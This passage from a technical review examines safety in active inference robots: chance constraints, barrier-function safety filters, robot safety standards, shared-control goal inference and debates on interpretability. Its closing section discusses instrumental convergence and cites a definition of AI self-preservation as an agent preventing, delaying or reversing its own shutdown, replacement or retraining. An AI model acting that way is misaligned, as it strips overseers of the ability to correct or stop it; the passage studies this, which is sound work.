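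Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two routes, and both would teach it the same amount. With the preferences above, the average penalties are

Fast: 0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 6.91 = 0.45

Slow: 0.70 × 0.105 + 0.30 × 2.31 = 0.77

| Route | On time | Late | Collision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Slow | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.77 |

The robot takes the fast route because it has the lower score, and it collides on one trip in twenty. This happens even though its designer made a collision 900 times less preferred than arriving on time.

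To reverse the choice, the designer would have to cut the preferred probability of a collision from one in a thousand to below about 1.6 in a million. That threshold applies only to these two routes. With a preferred probability of one in a million, the robot would reject this fast route but accept one with a 4% chance of collision, which scores 0.65. It would also return to the original fast route if the slow one began to run late 40% of the time, since the fast route would then score 0.79 and the slow one 0.99. Setting the preferred probability to zero would give an infinite score to every route with any chance of a collision, and a robot among people may have no other routes to choose from.

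The result also depends on the assumption about information. If the planner compares the routes by the risk term alone, the fast one scores 0.25 and the slow one 0.16, so the robot takes the slow route. This is because the slow route's arrival time is harder to predict, and the risk term gives lower scores to spread-out predictions. If the fast route had 2% collisions and 98% punctual arrivals, it would score 0.14 and the robot would again take it.

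A *chance constraint* avoids this trade-off. If the designer requires the probability of a collision to be at most 1%, the robot rules out the fast route, however punctual it is, and compares only the remaining routes. The literature does not always distinguish constraints from preferences. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, uses a single symbol, C, for "prior preferences or constraints".

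### What a 1% limit covers

A 1% limit on collision risk is much stricter for a whole trip than for each step. Over 100 independent steps, a 1% chance of collision at each gives a 63% chance of at least one. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, note that planners typically limit the risk at each step separately, which does not keep the whole task safe. One remedy is to divide the 1% among the steps, so that each of the 100 gets 0.01%. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) instead limits the expected number of collisions over the whole plan. This also caps the probability of at least one collision, because that probability can never exceed the expected number.

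Lew and colleagues prove a safety limit that covers the whole task, even when its length isn't known in advance. Their robot keeps a set of plausible models and accepts only movements that are safe under all of them. When carrying an unknown load, it first makes safe test movements to narrow the set, without loosening the limit to gain information. The proof assumes the robot starts where a known controller can keep it safe, that disturbances stay within known bounds, and that data from similar systems represent the new one well.

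Every chance constraint applies to the probability that the robot calculates. If the robot estimates the fast route's collision risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%, the route still satisfies the constraint. A world model that drops obstacles from its predictions would cause this kind of error. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method for planning around moving obstacles, and therefore also evaluates how well the method's collision risk estimates are calibrated.

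### Putting the constraint into the inference

Within active inference, van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, added the constraint to the factor graph as an extra node. Let Φ be the probability that the robot's belief q(x) assigns to the safe region, and ε the permitted probability of being outside it. If the belief breaks the limit, the node rescales it:

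q*(x) = q(x) × (1 − ε)/Φ inside the safe region

q*(x) = q(x) × ε/(1 − Φ) outside it

Suppose a drone has to stay above a minimum height. It believes it has a 90% chance of being above the minimum at the next step, and ε is 1%. The node multiplies the belief by 1.1 above the minimum and by 0.1 below it, which brings the probabilities to 99% and 1%. If the belief already satisfies the limit, the node does not change it.

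Changing a belief does not lift a drone, so the correction has to reach the motors:

1. Messages run forward from the current height and the planned commands to give a predicted height.
2. The node rescales this prediction. The result has a jump at the boundary, so the program replaces it with a smooth Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.
3. The Gaussian may break the limit slightly, so the program rescales it again until the violation falls within a set tolerance.
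4. A message runs back to the commands, and the program picks the ones that best fit the corrected prediction. It repeats the whole cycle until the commands settle.

The researchers simulated a drone that moved only up and down and had to stay above a height of 1. It measured its height exactly and had the average and variance of the wind. With a variance of 0.2, the drone has to aim for a height of about 2.04 to keep its chance of ending up below the limit to 1%. It climbed when it was too low and otherwise did nothing.

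They compared this drone with one that had an ordinary goal, a Gaussian preference centred on a height of 2 with 1% of its probability below 1. Over 10,000 runs that included a downdraught, the constrained drone mostly stayed within the 1% limit, while the other consistently exceeded it and wasted effort flying back down whenever it was too high. The excess can be small, since a drone that aims for exactly 2 in this wind falls below 1 about 1.3% of the time, and a slightly higher goal would fix that. The constraint has a clearer advantage when conditions change. If the wind's variance doubled and both drones' models included the change, the constrained one would aim for 2.47, while the other would still aim for 2 and fall below 1 5.7% of the time.

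The constraint is still not a hard limit, because it is weighed against everything else in the model. Adding a prior that favoured small commands made the drone's corrections gentler, and the drone spent longer violating the constraint. Suppose the prior halves each correction and a gust has pushed the drone down to 1. The drone aims for 1.52 next, which leaves a 12% chance of being too low. If it gets there, it aims for 1.78, with a 4% chance, and then for 1.91, with a 2% chance. The node corrects the belief each time, but the command makes only half the correction. In the 10,000 runs, this prior was so weak that it had practically no effect.

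Their constraint also applies to each step separately, and the version of free energy they used has no term for gathering information. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) later restored that term by adding another constraint, which requires future observations to provide a minimum amount of information. This constraint makes the robot look around but does not limit the actions it may take to do so.

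### Pushing the arm away from obstacles

Robot arms often avoid obstacles by a simpler method. The controller adds an attraction towards the goal to a repulsion from anything nearby. In the VERSES household robot, Pezzato and colleagues made the attraction proportional to the distance from the goal. The repulsion starts when a link of the arm comes within a distance γ of an obstacle. At a distance d, its strength is

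k(1/d − 1/γ)/d²

A similar term pushes each joint away from the ends of its range. The researchers adjusted the constants by hand until the arm performed well enough in their tests.

Suppose γ is 20 cm, k is 0.001, and the attraction is 1 m/s for every metre to the goal. If an obstacle blocks the way to a goal 0.5 m ahead, attraction and repulsion cancel when the hand is 10 cm from the obstacle. If the goal is 2 m ahead, they cancel at about 7 cm. A more distant goal therefore brings the arm closer to the obstacle, which may be a person. In both cases the arm stops short of its goal and may stay there unless a planner finds a way round.

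A real motor cannot produce the unlimited repulsion that, in theory, prevents the hand from ever touching the obstacle. At 2 cm, the formula gives a retreat speed of 112 m/s. The program also runs in discrete steps, and an obstacle can move between them. The repulsion may also end too early because it depends on the controller's estimate of the arm's position, which is biased toward the goal. As the arm moves past a person, the estimated position may already be clear of them while the real arm is still close.

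### Filtering the commands

A *control barrier function* gives a stronger guarantee. The designer defines a function h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not approach at all. A *safety filter* enforces this by taking the controller's command and sending the motors the nearest command that meets the condition.

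Suppose the hand must stay 0.2 m from a person, so that h is the distance minus 0.2 m, and α is 2 per second. The hand may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 0.7 m away and up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.3 m away. Unlike repulsion, the rule gives the same limits whether the goal is half a metre or two metres away. If the person reaches towards the robot at 0.5 m/s when the distance is 0.3 m, the rule requires the hand to retreat at 0.3 m/s.

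The guarantee is that a robot that starts inside the safe set stays there. It holds only if the model of the robot is accurate, the filter knows the true state, and the motors can carry out the filtered command in time. Several papers show what this involves in practice:

- Torque sets acceleration, which does not change position immediately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows that the basic condition therefore cannot enforce a position limit through acceleration commands. More advanced versions can, by taking the speed into account. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop.
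- The basic filter looks only at the present moment. According to *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), this can make the robot too cautious or leave it without any permitted command.
- The filter can spoil a controller that worked well without it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that it may create new resting points, where the robot stays safe but never finishes its task.

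Designers sometimes soften the condition so that a permitted command always exists. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) lets the robot break the limit around an operator's hand, with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which turns the limit back into a preference. Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, tested a ranked list of safety and performance tasks on a real arm in physical contact with people. Their method allows a safety task at any rank, so the designer must ensure that nothing ranks above the tasks that protect people.

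Barrier functions can also limit force, which the control laws of the early active inference arms did not do. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proves that they keep a soft robot's contact force within a chosen range, provided that the robot bends and moves as its model predicts.

A method called a "shield" may not guarantee safety. In *Chance-Constrained Information-Theoretic Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Safety Shielding*, Yin, Tsiotras and Berntorp (2024) simulated a race car whose planner tries out thousands of random command sequences. The shield penalizes sequences that break a barrier condition but does not forbid them. The researchers call it a heuristic because it is hard to find a function that provably works for systems with many variables. Unlike an earlier shield, theirs accounts for random disturbances,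 using a chance constraint.

| Planner | Crashes in 100 laps | Times over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 93 | 230 |
| Earlier shield | 8 | 13 |
| New shield, 5,000 samples | 4 | 10 |
| New shield, 20,000 samples | 0 | 1 or 2 |

The improvement is large but depends on having enough computing power. Even with no crashes in 100 laps, the true crash rate could be as high as about 3% per lap.

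### Can a filter wrap an active inference controller?

In principle, a safety filter can be added to an active inference robot. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that work with any kind of controller and change its commands only as much as safety requires. The paper also derives a formula that replaces the usual optimisation at every cycle, which would help in a torque loop that runs 1,000 times a second. There appears to be no published test of such a filter on an active inference robot.

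The safety filter needs a position estimate that is not biased by the goal, either from a separate estimator or from the unbiased controller of Baioumy and colleagues. It also needs variables with a known meaning, such as the distance to a person, and a learned hidden state does not provide these.

While the filter holds the arm back, the command in the original controllers keeps growing, as it does when a person holds the joint. When the person steps away, the arm may set off at the highest speed the filter allows. Feeding the filtered command back to the controller would prevent this build-up.

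If a safety filter limits a robot's commands, the robot's generative model needs to include that limit. Otherwise, the model will predict that the original command takes effect, and the arm will move much less than predicted. If the robot learns its precisions, it may then treat a working encoder as faulty. The planner may also choose the same blocked movement repeatedly. The filter should still be independent of the planner, in case the planner's model is wrong.

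### What the safety rules require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and the information manufacturers must supply. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) calls the new edition the first major revision since 2011. Functional safety concerns protective functions, such as an emergency stop, that must work when needed. The standard also covers operating modes. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, operators should be able to lock the mode selector in each position, and each position should allow only one mode.

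The standard treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so certifying an arm does not certify the workplace around it. It also excludes consumer robots and service robots in places open to the public. It would cover a Panda arm in a factory, but not a household robot like the one VERSES simulated or a robot that stocks shelves among customers.

Murphy's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026) explains that the European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that the two laws will not overlap, so a machine that reaches the market on 19 January still has to meet the directive. The new requirements cover the safety and reliability of control systems and their protection against corruption. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives wanted to postpone some of these requirements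 until 11 December 2027.

The rules for AI in machinery are less settled. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the EU Council approved a package of amendments in June. According to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), the package took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never applies the emergency brake, with no record to show why.

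No public report seems to describe an active inference robot being assessed against ISO 10218 or the Machinery Regulation. Any approval of the Panda arm's built-in protective stop would not cover the research software that controlled the arm. A company seeking approval would probably find it easiest to keep the stop separate from the control software, with active inference choosing the movements and a simpler, independently tested system able to stop them.

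## Inferring what a person wants

A robot can avoid hurting someone by obeying limits on distance or force, but it needs other information to work out which of two objects that person wants. In active inference, the robot treats the person's goal as another hidden state and infers it from observations of their movements or joystick commands.

### Reading a goal from commands

Suppose somebody steers a robot arm with a joystick. A cup stands straight ahead of the gripper, and a box of tissues is 60 degrees to the left. After each command a, the robot updates its belief about the goal g by Bayes' rule:

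P_new(g) ∝ P(a|s, g) × P_old(g)

Here s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings. The likelihood P(a|s, g) is the robot's model of the operator. It gives the probability that an operator with goal g would give command a in state s. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this probability proportional to exp(β cos φ), where φ is the angle between the operator's command and the movement the robot would make towards that goal. The constant β works like a precision because it sets how strongly each command affects the robot's estimate of the goal.

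With β = 1, a push straight ahead is 1.65 times as likely from someone who wants the cup. If the robot starts with even odds, its belief in the cup rises to 62% after one such push and 82% after three. With β = 4, a single push takes it to 88%.

### Asking before acting

Da Costa and colleagues wanted uncertain robots to ask for guidance, and expected free energy gives them a way to decide when. Suppose the robot can fetch the cup or ask which object the person wants, and the designer sets preferred probabilities of 0.6 for delivering the right object, 0.3 for delivering nothing yet and 0.1 for delivering the wrong one. As at the shelf, either action settles the question, since the person will accept or refuse the cup, so the preferences decide. If b is the belief that the person wants the cup, the penalties are

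Fetch: 0.51b + 2.30(1 − b)

Ask: 1.20

The robot asks only if b is below 61%. After four pushes straight ahead, b is 88%, so the robot fetches the cup, although it estimates about a one-in-eight chance of being wrong. A designer who wants the robot to ask more often has to make wrong deliveries less preferred.

Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, a theory paper, describe an agent that sits between a user and an existing machine and interprets one for the other. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, simulated such an agent. A user had secretly chosen two of four circles, and a flat arm with three to six links had to touch both at once with any part of its length. Each cycle had four steps:

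1. The arm's controller generated 32 or 64 random movements and predicted where each would leave the arm.
2. A separate program, the broker, chose the movement that would reveal most about the user's choice and showed the user a preview of it.
3. The user answered "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", and the broker updated its belief about the six possible pairs.
4. The controller weighted each circle by the probability that it was a target, planned again and moved the arm for 0.03 to 0.05 seconds.

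The experiment used a simulated user, not real people. Its answers were random, but it was more likely to be satisfied with a preview that covered the chosen circles better than the other candidates did. The broker interpreted the answers with the same formula that produced them, so its model of the user was correct by design. The only baseline was the same controller given the targets directly. Each arm ran 144 episodes in each condition.

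| Links | Success, targets known | Success, targets inferred | Broker's best guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 72% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 78% | 17% |
| All | 97.9% | 73.4% | |

With six links, the broker's best guess was no better than picking one of the six pairs at random, yet the arm succeeded in 78% of episodes. Paterson and colleagues point out that the controller uses the probability of each circle, so it can work without knowing the exact pair. But touching the wrong circles carried no penalty, and an episode counted as a success if the arm covered both targets at any moment. An arm that asked nothing and tried to cover all four circles might also have done well. The study didn't test such an arm, so it is unclear how much the questions helped.

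The questions would also tire a real user. In a typical successful episode with six links, the user answered about 50 questions while the arm moved for 1.5 seconds in total. The broker chose questions only for the information they would provide, and the researchers had switched off the information term in the arm's controller. No part of the system weighed the value of a question against the trouble of answering it, which is the trade-off that expected free energy is supposed to handle.

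Robots can also try to find out a person's goal without active inference. The robot in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) switches the joystick to the control mode in which the user's next command should reveal the most about their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) addresses tasks in which several goals begin with the same actions. In *Interactive inference* (2022), two simulated active inference agents had to press the same button, and the one that knew which button to press took a less direct path to give its partner an early cue. The detour followed from expected free energy, without separate programming.

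### Inferring how the operator senses the robot

The hidden state can be something other than a goal. Falcone (2026), in *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator*, simulated a controller for remotely operated arms and prostheses that estimates how strongly the operator feels that the device is part of their own body. In the model, this sense of embodiment is scored 0, 1 or 2. A second hidden state is how much the operator relies on vision versus *proprioception*, the sense of where one's limbs are, with five types ranging from one extreme to the other.

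Each second, the controller reads the operator's pupil size, three measures of gaze, and whether the task is succeeding. Every five seconds, it can change how strong the feedback is and which sense receives it. In this model, it matters a great deal whether the setting suits the operator. A strongly visual operator has a 25% chance per second of moving up a level with strong visual feedback. With strong mixed feedback, that chance is 3%, and the chance of moving down is 25%.

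Again, no people took part. Falcone ran 300 synthetic operators through two-minute sessions. Embodiment in the table is the average over the last minute.

| Controller | Embodiment | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed setting | 0.73 | 82% |
| Settings copied from another operator's session | 0.78 | 82% |
| Trial and error without an operator model (UCB) | 1.30 | 80% |
| Minimising a proxy for prediction error | 1.35 | 74% |
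| Simple rule using one gaze signal | 1.63 | 89% |
| Active inference | 1.68 | 90% |
| The same, without the information term | 1.68 | 90% |
| Best setting for each operator, known in advance | 1.69 | 91% |

Copying another operator's settings had almost no benefit, so the improvement came from inferring what each operator needed, not just from changing settings. The controller could often choose the right setting even when it misidentified the operator's type, because neighbouring types often need the same one. After 30 seconds, its best guess about type was wrong for a quarter of operators, but 89% already had the setting that suited them.

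The information term made no difference for any of the 300 operators. In a variant where neither the signals nor task success reflected embodiment, the term caused the controller to keep moving away from the best fixed setting, and embodiment fell by 0.24. Without the term, the controller stayed at that setting and embodiment did not fall. The controller that minimised prediction error had a version of the dark-room problem. It spent 19% of the session at the weakest feedback, because feedback the operator never receives cannot conflict with what they expect.

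### Who gives way in a push

People also show a robot what they want by taking hold of it. *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle* (Sawada, Ohata and Tani, 2023) tested this on Torobo, a humanoid robot controlled by a PV-RNN, the predictive network from Tani's group. The robot had learned four cyclic arm movements and some of the transitions between them. While it performed one movement, an experimenter held both its arms and tried to push it into another.

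The network minimises a free energy in which a number w, the *meta-prior*, multiplies the complexity term. A large w makes it costly for the robot to depart from what it expected to do. In a simplified version with one joint, let m be the angle the robot expected, y the angle where the person holds the joint, and π_p and π_y the precisions of the prior and the sensor. The estimate settles at

μ = (π_y y + wπ_p m) / (π_y + wπ_p)

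Suppose m is 0, y is 1, and π_p is 100 times π_y. With w at 0.01, the estimate is 0.5, halfway to the person's position. With w at 0.1, the estimate is 0.09, so it has hardly moved from m.

The controller turns this disagreement into force. It sets the joint's next target to

current angle + k_r × (predicted angle − current angle) + k_p × (person's torque)

where k_r and k_p are fixed gains. To hold the joint still, the person has to cancel the middle term, so the torque they need is proportional to the gap between the robot's prediction and the actual angle. If the robot predicts that the joint will be at its estimate, the gap is 0.5 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, and the person has to push almost twice as hard. The controller also ignores very small torques and counts large ones only up to a maximum. If the robot's own term exceeds that maximum, pushing harder no longer changes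 the target.

The experiment followed this pattern. The experimenter needed significantly more torque when w was larger, across three trained networks and w values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Above 0.1, starting a transition became so hard that the experimenter followed the robot instead. Below 0.01, the robot's movements became noisy. With w at 0.01, transitions the robot had never learned took more force than familiar ones, and only 24 of 30 attempts succeeded.

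That last result is a problem for safety. Someone who shoves an arm away from their face is unlikely to use a movement from the robot's training, so the robot would resist most when yielding mattered most. In these trials, the person was an experimenter following a planned sequence, so the trials don't show how a surprised person would fare.

*Cognitive and motor compliance in intentional human-robot interaction* (Chame and Tani, 2019) describes an earlier design that avoids part of the problem. A joint switched to a yielding mode whenever outside torque passed a threshold, whatever the network predicted. One person guided three versions of Torobo, trained with different values of w, through 54 trials. The average torque was about 1.8 newton-metres with the rigid and moderate robots and 2.0 with the flexible one, so more rigid predictions did not make the arm harder to move.

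The same experiment gives a reason to be cautious about results from simulated users. In simulation, the flexible robot adopted the intended movement best, with a score of 84%, compared with 76% for the moderate robot and 47% for the rigid one. With a real person, the averages were 35%, 62% and 23%, in the same order. The flexible robot had become erratic, and the person struggled to guide it.

A robot can also adjust w during an interaction. *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that lowers w when mismatch builds up and raises it again once the mismatch has passed. This reduced the physical conflict on the robot's side. But w drops only after mismatch has built up, so the robot is still stiffer when the person starts to push.

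### When the robot is sure of the wrong goal

In the joystick example, the person might want the tissues but first steer straight ahead to get around a bottle. The operator model doesn't include the bottle, so after three pushes the robot assigns an 82% probability to the cup. If it counts ten readings a second as separate evidence, one second of pushing raises that probability to 99.3%. The robot is then far too confident to ask what the person wants, and its help works against a correct command.

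A list of goals that leaves out the right one has the same effect. If the list contains only the cup and the tissues, but the person wants a sponge just behind the cup, the two probabilities still add up to 1 and the cup gets most of the total. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) acknowledge that their method has this limit, because it compares the operator with a fixed set of modelled behaviours and cannot identify any other. They warn that a poor model of the person can cause the robot to assist at the wrong time or too strongly.

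Falcone measured the effect of such an error. When one gaze signal revealed nothing about the operator's senses but the controller still relied on it, the gain over the fixed setting fell from 0.92 to 0.06. Setting the controller to treat the signal as uninformative brought the gain back to 0.64, and a short calibration at the start of each session raised it to 0.89. When operators changed type halfway through, a controller that assumed types never change kept its first conclusion, and for about half a minute the operators were worse off than with the fixed setting. Allowing for a small chance of change every second restored the full benefit. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues' robot similarly gives old evidence less weight over time.

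Fu and colleagues built several protections into a shared-autonomy system that uses Bayesian inference without active inference:

- A language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, so the list is not fixed.
- No goal can exceed a probability of 95%. In the joystick example, six pushes towards the tissues would bring the robot back from 95% to even odds, while ten would be needed from 99.3%.
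- If the person's command points more than 90 degrees away from the help for every listed goal, the robot returns full control. This would not catch the sponge, which lies in nearly the same direction as the cup.
- The robot helps only when its belief exceeds 80%, and its command then counts for just 10% of the movement.

The last protection matters most when the inference fails. The arm's movement is α × (robot's command) + (1 − α) × (person's command). If the two commands are for full speed in opposite directions and α is 0.1, the arm moves in the person's direction at 80% of full speed. If α is 0.6, it moves in the robot's direction at 20%.

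Other systems tie α to confidence. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) measures confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely goals, so the robot gives no assistance when they are equally likely. This works well when the model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but a wrong model that produces high confidence also gives the robot more control. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) uses the full probability distribution over goals instead of only the most likely goal. This helps most when goals are ambiguous, but it has the same weakness.

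Unlike the two simulation studies, Fu and colleagues tested their system with people. Twelve participants did tabletop tasks with a joystick-controlled arm, using the joystick alone, the new system, and two recent alternatives. With the new system, they succeeded as often and finished as quickly as with the joystick alone but spent less time steering, and eleven of the twelve preferred it. Participants complained that one alternative, CASPER, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The other, SAPS, blended their commands with those of a vision-language-action model and "often resisted their inputs", even though they had told it their goal in words. So even when the robot had the right goal, its movements could still conflict with how the person wanted to reach it.

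A low α limits how much the robot helps. By the formula, if the person lets go of the joystick, the arm continues at a tenth of the speed the robot would choose. People with motor impairments, for whom many of these systems are intended, may need more assistance, but a higher α would make it harder for them to overrule a wrong guess.

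## Whether people can inspect, predict and correct these robots

Overruling a robot's wrong guess corrects only one movement. To prevent the robot from repeating the mistake, an engineer has to find out why it happened. Advocates of active inference see being able to trace a mistake to its cause as one of the approach's main advantages.

### Tracing a bad action to its cause

An active inference planner stores its beliefs, its preferences and its model of the world separately, and combines them in a fixed order. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that an observer can therefore reconstruct any action step by step. They attribute unexpected actions to "mis-specified beliefs, unusual preferences, or incorrect model assumptions", and never to the decision rule.

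Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf without looking and breaks a glass that was already there. Its log could show any of these causes:

| Fault | Belief that the shelf is clear | Camera accuracy in the model | Preference for success, no contact, collision | Score, place blindly | Score, look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd preference | 50% | 100% | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Wrong belief | 90% | 100% | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
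| Wrong model of a perfect camera | 50% | 70% | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Each robot chooses the action with the lowest score, so all three place the cup without looking, but each needs a different repair. The engineer has to change the first robot's preferences, find the source of the second's belief, and correct one number in the third's camera table. A neural network that turns images directly into movements has no separate preferences, beliefs or camera table to check.

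Da Costa and colleagues add that a supervisor could watch the robot evaluate its plans and take back control before it moves. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023), Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues propose that the robot should also explain itself. In their design, one level of the model chooses actions. A second level treats the first level's beliefs as data and infers what the system is attending to, and a third tracks where that attention is. A language model then puts the result into words.

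The last step could undo some of the benefit. Albarracin and colleagues themselves count language models as "black box" systems, and a model's fluent explanation may not match the numbers that produced the action. An engineer would still have to check the explanation against the log.

None of these three papers tests whether the explanations help people. One is a position paper, one proposes an architecture, and the third simulates an agent in a small maze. In a direct test, researchers would plant faults like those in the table in an active inference robot and comparable faults in a robot with a learned controller. Operators would then try to predict what each robot would do next and identify its fault. Albarracin and colleagues expect their models to be readable by users who are "fluent in the operation of such models", but many people who work beside robots lack that fluency.

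### When different causes look the same

Without the log, nobody could tell the three robots apart. More observation helps only if the observer can settle one of the unknowns. If all three robots faced a shelf they had no information about, the second would presumably look first, while the other two would still place the cup without looking. That test assumes a robot without information considers each possibility equally likely, which is itself a guess about its beliefs.

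If a model of an agent fails to predict its behaviour, the mistake could be in the assumed reward or in the assumed way of forming beliefs, and an observer cannot tell which from behaviour alone. A commenter on *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, raises this as an objection to reinforcement learning. But the commenter also says that, in a POMDP, one can translate a reinforcement learning agent into an active inference agent, or the reverse, by choosing a suitable reward and inference method. The ambiguity therefore affects both. Access to separately stored beliefs and goals helps the engineer, but a conventional planner with a belief and a reward function offers that too.

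In the basic motor controller, even the log is hard to interpret, because the goal is part of the belief. In the earlier example, a person held a joint at 0.4 radians, the goal was 1 radian, and the estimate settled at 0.52. If a second robot has a goal of 0.64 radians and a prior precision of 4 instead of 1, its estimate also settles at 0.52 and its command grows at the same rate, so the person feels the same push from both robots. After the person lets go, the first robot's joint comes to rest at 1 radian and the second's at 0.64.

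The example also shows that auditing only the robot's goals is not enough, because hand-set precisions can change what it does just as much. They did so at the shelf and when the Keio robot chose between moving a ball and looking in a pot.

### A readable model can still be wrong

Wilson and colleagues write that an agent needs some belief about the world, "however correct", and that what matters is having the model. That may be enough to call something an agent, but safety also depends on whether the model is correct. When the Ghent robot spun its wheels against a wall that its lidar had misjudged, a log of its beliefs would have been clear and consistent but wrong.

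Their list of possible faults is also incomplete. It assumes the agent finds the policy with the lowest expected free energy, but real planners search only some policies and approximate their scores. In the Reactivity Maze, the standard planner often skipped the informative cue because of how it searched, with no fault in its preferences or its model of the maze. An engineer who checked only beliefs, preferences and model assumptions would have missed the cause.

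Learned world models further weaken the case for inspection, because their hidden states have no assigned meaning. The case is strongest for small, hand-written models.

### Does the principle help anyone predict a robot?

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Byrnes argues that the principle makes control systems harder to think about. He accepts that the cortex may make predictions and learn from its errors, but he objects to the principle as a theory of everything the brain does. He argues that the principle is true by definition of anything that maintains itself, so one can derive any of its consequences without it.

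Byrnes illustrates this with a thermostat. An engineer sees a switch that turns on a heater when the room is cold. In the language of active inference, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes then asks what happens if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate.

If the two thermostats are set to 19 and 21 degrees, the AND gate runs the heater only when the room is colder than both settings, so the room stays near 19. With the OR gate, it stays near 21. Someone who treated the settings as two equally precise predictions might average them and expect 20, which is wrong in both cases. A careful modeller could include the gate and get the right answer, but it follows immediately from the ordinary description.

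Byrnes also objects to treating perception and action as one process. After a wrong prediction, an agent observes what it should have predicted, but after a bad action it doesn't observe what would have happened if it had acted differently. He concludes that perception and action need different learning algorithms.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, from March 2023, argues that control theory works well for machines that people have designed, but describes brains and large neural networks incompletely, because these are grown or trained. It adds that a more general theory might apply to future AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. The reply accepts that perception and action may run on separate algorithms, but argues that studying them together is still useful because each constantly affects the other.

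Byrnes's argument is more convincing for the motor controllers, which behave much like ordinary integral control. For planning under uncertainty, the framework gives engineers something more specific, a score that includes information. But that score doesn't follow from the free energy principle (FEP) either. The reply concedes that active inference is best seen as "merely inspired by the FEP", with the agent's preferences as a separate assumption.

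In December 2024, Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it, which he considers incompatible with the foundations of active inference. On Wilson and colleagues' account, this objection doesn't apply to POMDP planners, which keep beliefs about the present apart from preferences over future observations. A robot with such a planner can believe that the cup is on the floor and prefer it on the shelf. But the objection applies to the basic motor controller, whose position estimate moves towards the goal. It also fits the optimistic inference that Nuijten and colleagues later had to remove from a planner. In the comments, Byrnes recommends keeping plans and desires apart from beliefs and updating them differently, as the unbiased controller does with its goal.

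The commenter who raised the ambiguity also suggests a way to make agents more predictable. Engineers would record the actions people take in some job and the results, then train an agent to reproduce the distributions of both. A second agent would aim for better results while keeping the human distribution of actions, which should rule out drastic measures. Byrnes replies that many important human actions, such as thinking, are invisible, and that innovation means doing things that are not in the data. A simpler problem for robots is that an agent that matches people perfectly also makes their mistakes, such as knocking over one glass in a thousand.

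### How staying switched on can become a goal

The free energy principle describes systems that maintain themselves, but it doesn't give them a motive to do so, so building a robot on it is no reason to expect the robot to try to survive. Friston points out in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the founding papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". A robot arm keeps its shape because it is made of metal, and it would do so even with its controller switched off.

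In de Vries's account of planning, the designer specifies preferences as an additional assumption. A robot therefore has a direct reason to keep running only if its designer gives it one, such as a preference for a charged battery.

It can also have an indirect reason to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) summarises the general argument that staying on is useful for almost any goal, because an agent cannot achieve most goals after shutdown. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. *SurvAIval* (2026) defines self-preservation as an agent preventing, delaying or reversing its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, where the incentive comes from its objective.

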